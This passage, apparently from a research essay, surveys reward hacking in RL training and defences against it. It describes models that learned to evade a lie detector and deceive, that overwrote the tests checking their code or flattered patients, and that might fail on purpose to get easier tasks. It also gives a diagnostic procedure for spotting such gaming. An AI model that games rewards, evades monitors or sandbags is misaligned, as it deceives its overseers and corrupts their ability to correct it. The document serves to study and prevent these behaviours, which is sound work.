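*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested when training with a lie detector produces honest models. Cundy and Gleave built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers, one true and one deceptive. They labeled the pairs assuming that human raters would prefer a lie unless the detector caught it. An uncaught lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1.

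If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, and the model can't tell which ones, a lie is worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than 1, the value of telling the truth, when $t$ is above one-third. Cundy and Gleave could set their detector to catch from about 35% to 99.8% of lies, so honesty should nearly always have been the better policy for a model that lied at random. Yet in some runs with GRPO, models learned to produce lies that got past the detector and ended up deceiving more than 85% of the time.

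Training with GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training strongly penalized moving away from the starting model. Training with DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answers, so it has less chance to find a lie that evades the detector. That protection would be hard to keep in an adaptive curriculum, where the model has to produce its own attempts.

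### The case for penalties

Doing nothing also has risks, because training will reinforce gaming every time a rollout exploits a rewarded loophole. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalized agent completed more tasks without cheating than the unpenalized one. OpenAI says that light pressure on the chain of thought can produce more capable and better-aligned models, but it advises extreme caution because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

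*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* gives stronger support. It trains a small Qwen model in two environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that check its code, and in the other, it earns part of the reward by flattering a medical patient. The study compares penalties with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. The best interventions did about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, but imperfect monitors remained a problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third environment and warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasion.

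Penalties make most sense when a program can check the offense directly. For example, a program can check whether a model has overwritten a test file, regardless of what the model wrote in its chain of thought. A judge that infers bad intent from text is much easier to evade. A developer who uses such a judge could keep a second detector that never affects the reward, and watch for cases where their results begin to differ. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes tests for tracking how much a model's reasoning still reveals, because changes in training could make it reveal less.

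*A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests a gentler way to use a detector. When the detector flags misbehavior, training would teach the model to take a corrective action afterward rather than punish the misbehavior, which should then stay visible. This approach, which the post does not test, resembles giving students extra exercises on what they skipped.

### Removing the payoff

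The agent that OpenAI was training found two hacks that worked in nearly all its environments. Its rate of cheating rose sharply each time, then fell after staff fixed the bugs that made the hacks possible. A fix like this gives the model nothing to conceal, but somebody has to notice the loophole first. Developers can remove some incentives from a diagnosis loop in advance, though this usually makes training somewhat less effective. Context swapping is one such attempt, but it worked only in simple environments.

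#### Held-out tests

Selecting models by their scores on a held-out test removes the advantage a model gets from having easier tasks in training. The test can also reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the reward, like the solver's failure in *Survive or Collapse*.

The model can't practice on held-out test problems, and a useful test needs a lot of them. With 400 problems and a score near 50%, chance variation is about 2.5 percentage points, or 3.5 points for the difference between two models. A developer who changes the training after every look at the results is also slowly adapting the training to the test, so she needs another test, used rarely, for final decisions.

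#### Withdrawing hints

A model can't keep benefiting from hints that end on a fixed schedule. PieceHint, which withdraws hints this way, led to slightly better results than leaving them in place. Withdrawing them too early is a risk, however. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time with a hint and 5% without. Removing the hint lowers the chance that eight rollouts include both successes and failures from 99% to 34%, so the problem produces about two-thirds fewer updates.

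#### Reference tasks the proposer can't see

*CompassPlay* bases the proposer's reward on reference problems. In the theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see its reference and copied it. In the coding experiment, the 32 reference problems never appeared in the prompt, so the proposer had no text to copy. The two experiments also differed in subject and models, so they don't show how much of the difference came from hiding the references.

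In coding, calculating the new reward increased the computing time for a 200-step run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). With 69 GPU-hours each, the new reward beat the difficulty reward by only about 1 percentage point on coding and 0.7 on math, and at 40 GPU-hours the difficulty reward was ahead on both. The method did better in theorem proving, where the version with the penalty for copying matched the difficulty reward's final total of solved theorems using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though *CompassPlay* ran each version only once.

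Blocking the known exploit was not enough to make the proposer useful. A proposer rewarded only for writing theorems unlike its reference also stopped copying, but its solver proved about 8 fewer target theorems than one trained with the difficulty reward. The hidden problems affect which tasks the solver gets, so they are not a held-out test. A proposer could still learn to write tasks that match those 32 problems without teaching the solver much else, and the developer would need separate problems to measure progress.

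#### Limits on answer review

In *Revising Answers to Items in Computerized Adaptive Tests*, Stocking warned that letting examinees revise freely can give them control over which questions the test selects. She simulated three ways of restricting revision, and two kept the test fair and accurate even when examinees exploited revision as fully as they could.

A common restriction divides the test into blocks and lets examinees change answers only within the current block. Suppose a 30-question test has six blocks of five. An examinee who fails the first block on purpose has to correct it before moving on, so the second block starts from her corrected answers and she can't make the whole test easy.

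In earlier studies cited by Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005) in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, letting examinees review answers within blocks of questions controlled the distortion from deliberate wrong answers, took less time and satisfied most examinees. Review within blocks may not stop the Kingsbury strategy of changing an answer when the next question seems easier, because examinees can still notice the drop in difficulty. Vispoel and colleagues tested six versions of that strategy, and even the best produced no average gain. Examinees did best when they reviewed their answers in the usual way.

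A model in training usually has no chance to revise, but some agents can submit work several times. The curriculum could ignore early submissions and choose new tasks only after a block of final results. This would stop an agent from failing first, getting an easier task, and then correcting the failure. The curriculum would also react more slowly, so the model would use more rollouts on problems it had already mastered.

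### When a solve rate suddenly falls

Suppose a model's solve rate on geometry problems falls from 80% to 50% in a day of training. The developer should first stop the curriculum from adapting, because new tasks would change the evidence, and save a copy of the current model. She should also hold off on penalties until she knows the cause. The procedure below starts with the easiest checks and the most common causes. It combines methods from several fields, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

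1. *Have the problems changed?* Give yesterday's model and today's model the same 200 geometry problems, drawn from both days. If both do well on the old problems and badly on the new ones, the new problems are harder or faulty. If only today's model does worse, the model has changed. With one attempt per problem, chance variation in a gap of this size is about 4.5 percentage points, so a drop of 30 points would be unmistakable.

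2. *Is a task or checker faulty?* Confirm that a known solution passes and an empty answer fails, then read some of the failed attempts. This is worth doing even if only today's model got worse, because it may have started writing correct answers in a form that the checker rejects. Faults are common in generated tasks, as Huang and colleagues found when they built tasks for ProbeAgent.

3. *Has the model lost the ability?* Test geometry with the anchor tasks and in a setting that looks nothing like training. If the model fails everywhere, it has probably lost the skill, and ordinary practice should restore it, though the model could also be holding back everywhere. If it still solves 80% elsewhere, something about training is producing the failures.

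4. *Does failing pay?* Look for any reward that training credits to a failed attempt, such as the reward from an easier task later in the same rollout. If there is one, continue training two copies of the model, one with the payoff and one without. If the failures fade only in the copy without the payoff, the payoff was sustaining them, which points to unplanned exploitation. This costs two extra training runs, so it makes sense only after the first three checks.

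5. *Does the model act on beliefs about its training?* Keep the problems the same, but vary what the prompt says will follow from failure, using wording the model hasn't seen in training. If the solve rate moves as each stated rule predicts, deliberate gaming becomes a serious possibility. The chain of thought may help to explain the result, especially if nobody has trained the model to avoid incriminating thoughts. If the solve rate stays the same, the model may not believe the prompts, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

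The causes can also occur together. A model might lose some of its skill in geometry, get easier problems as a result, and then learn to keep failing because a flaw in the reward favors failure. The third check would show a partial loss of ability, and a developer who stopped there would add more geometry practice while the training continued to reward failure.
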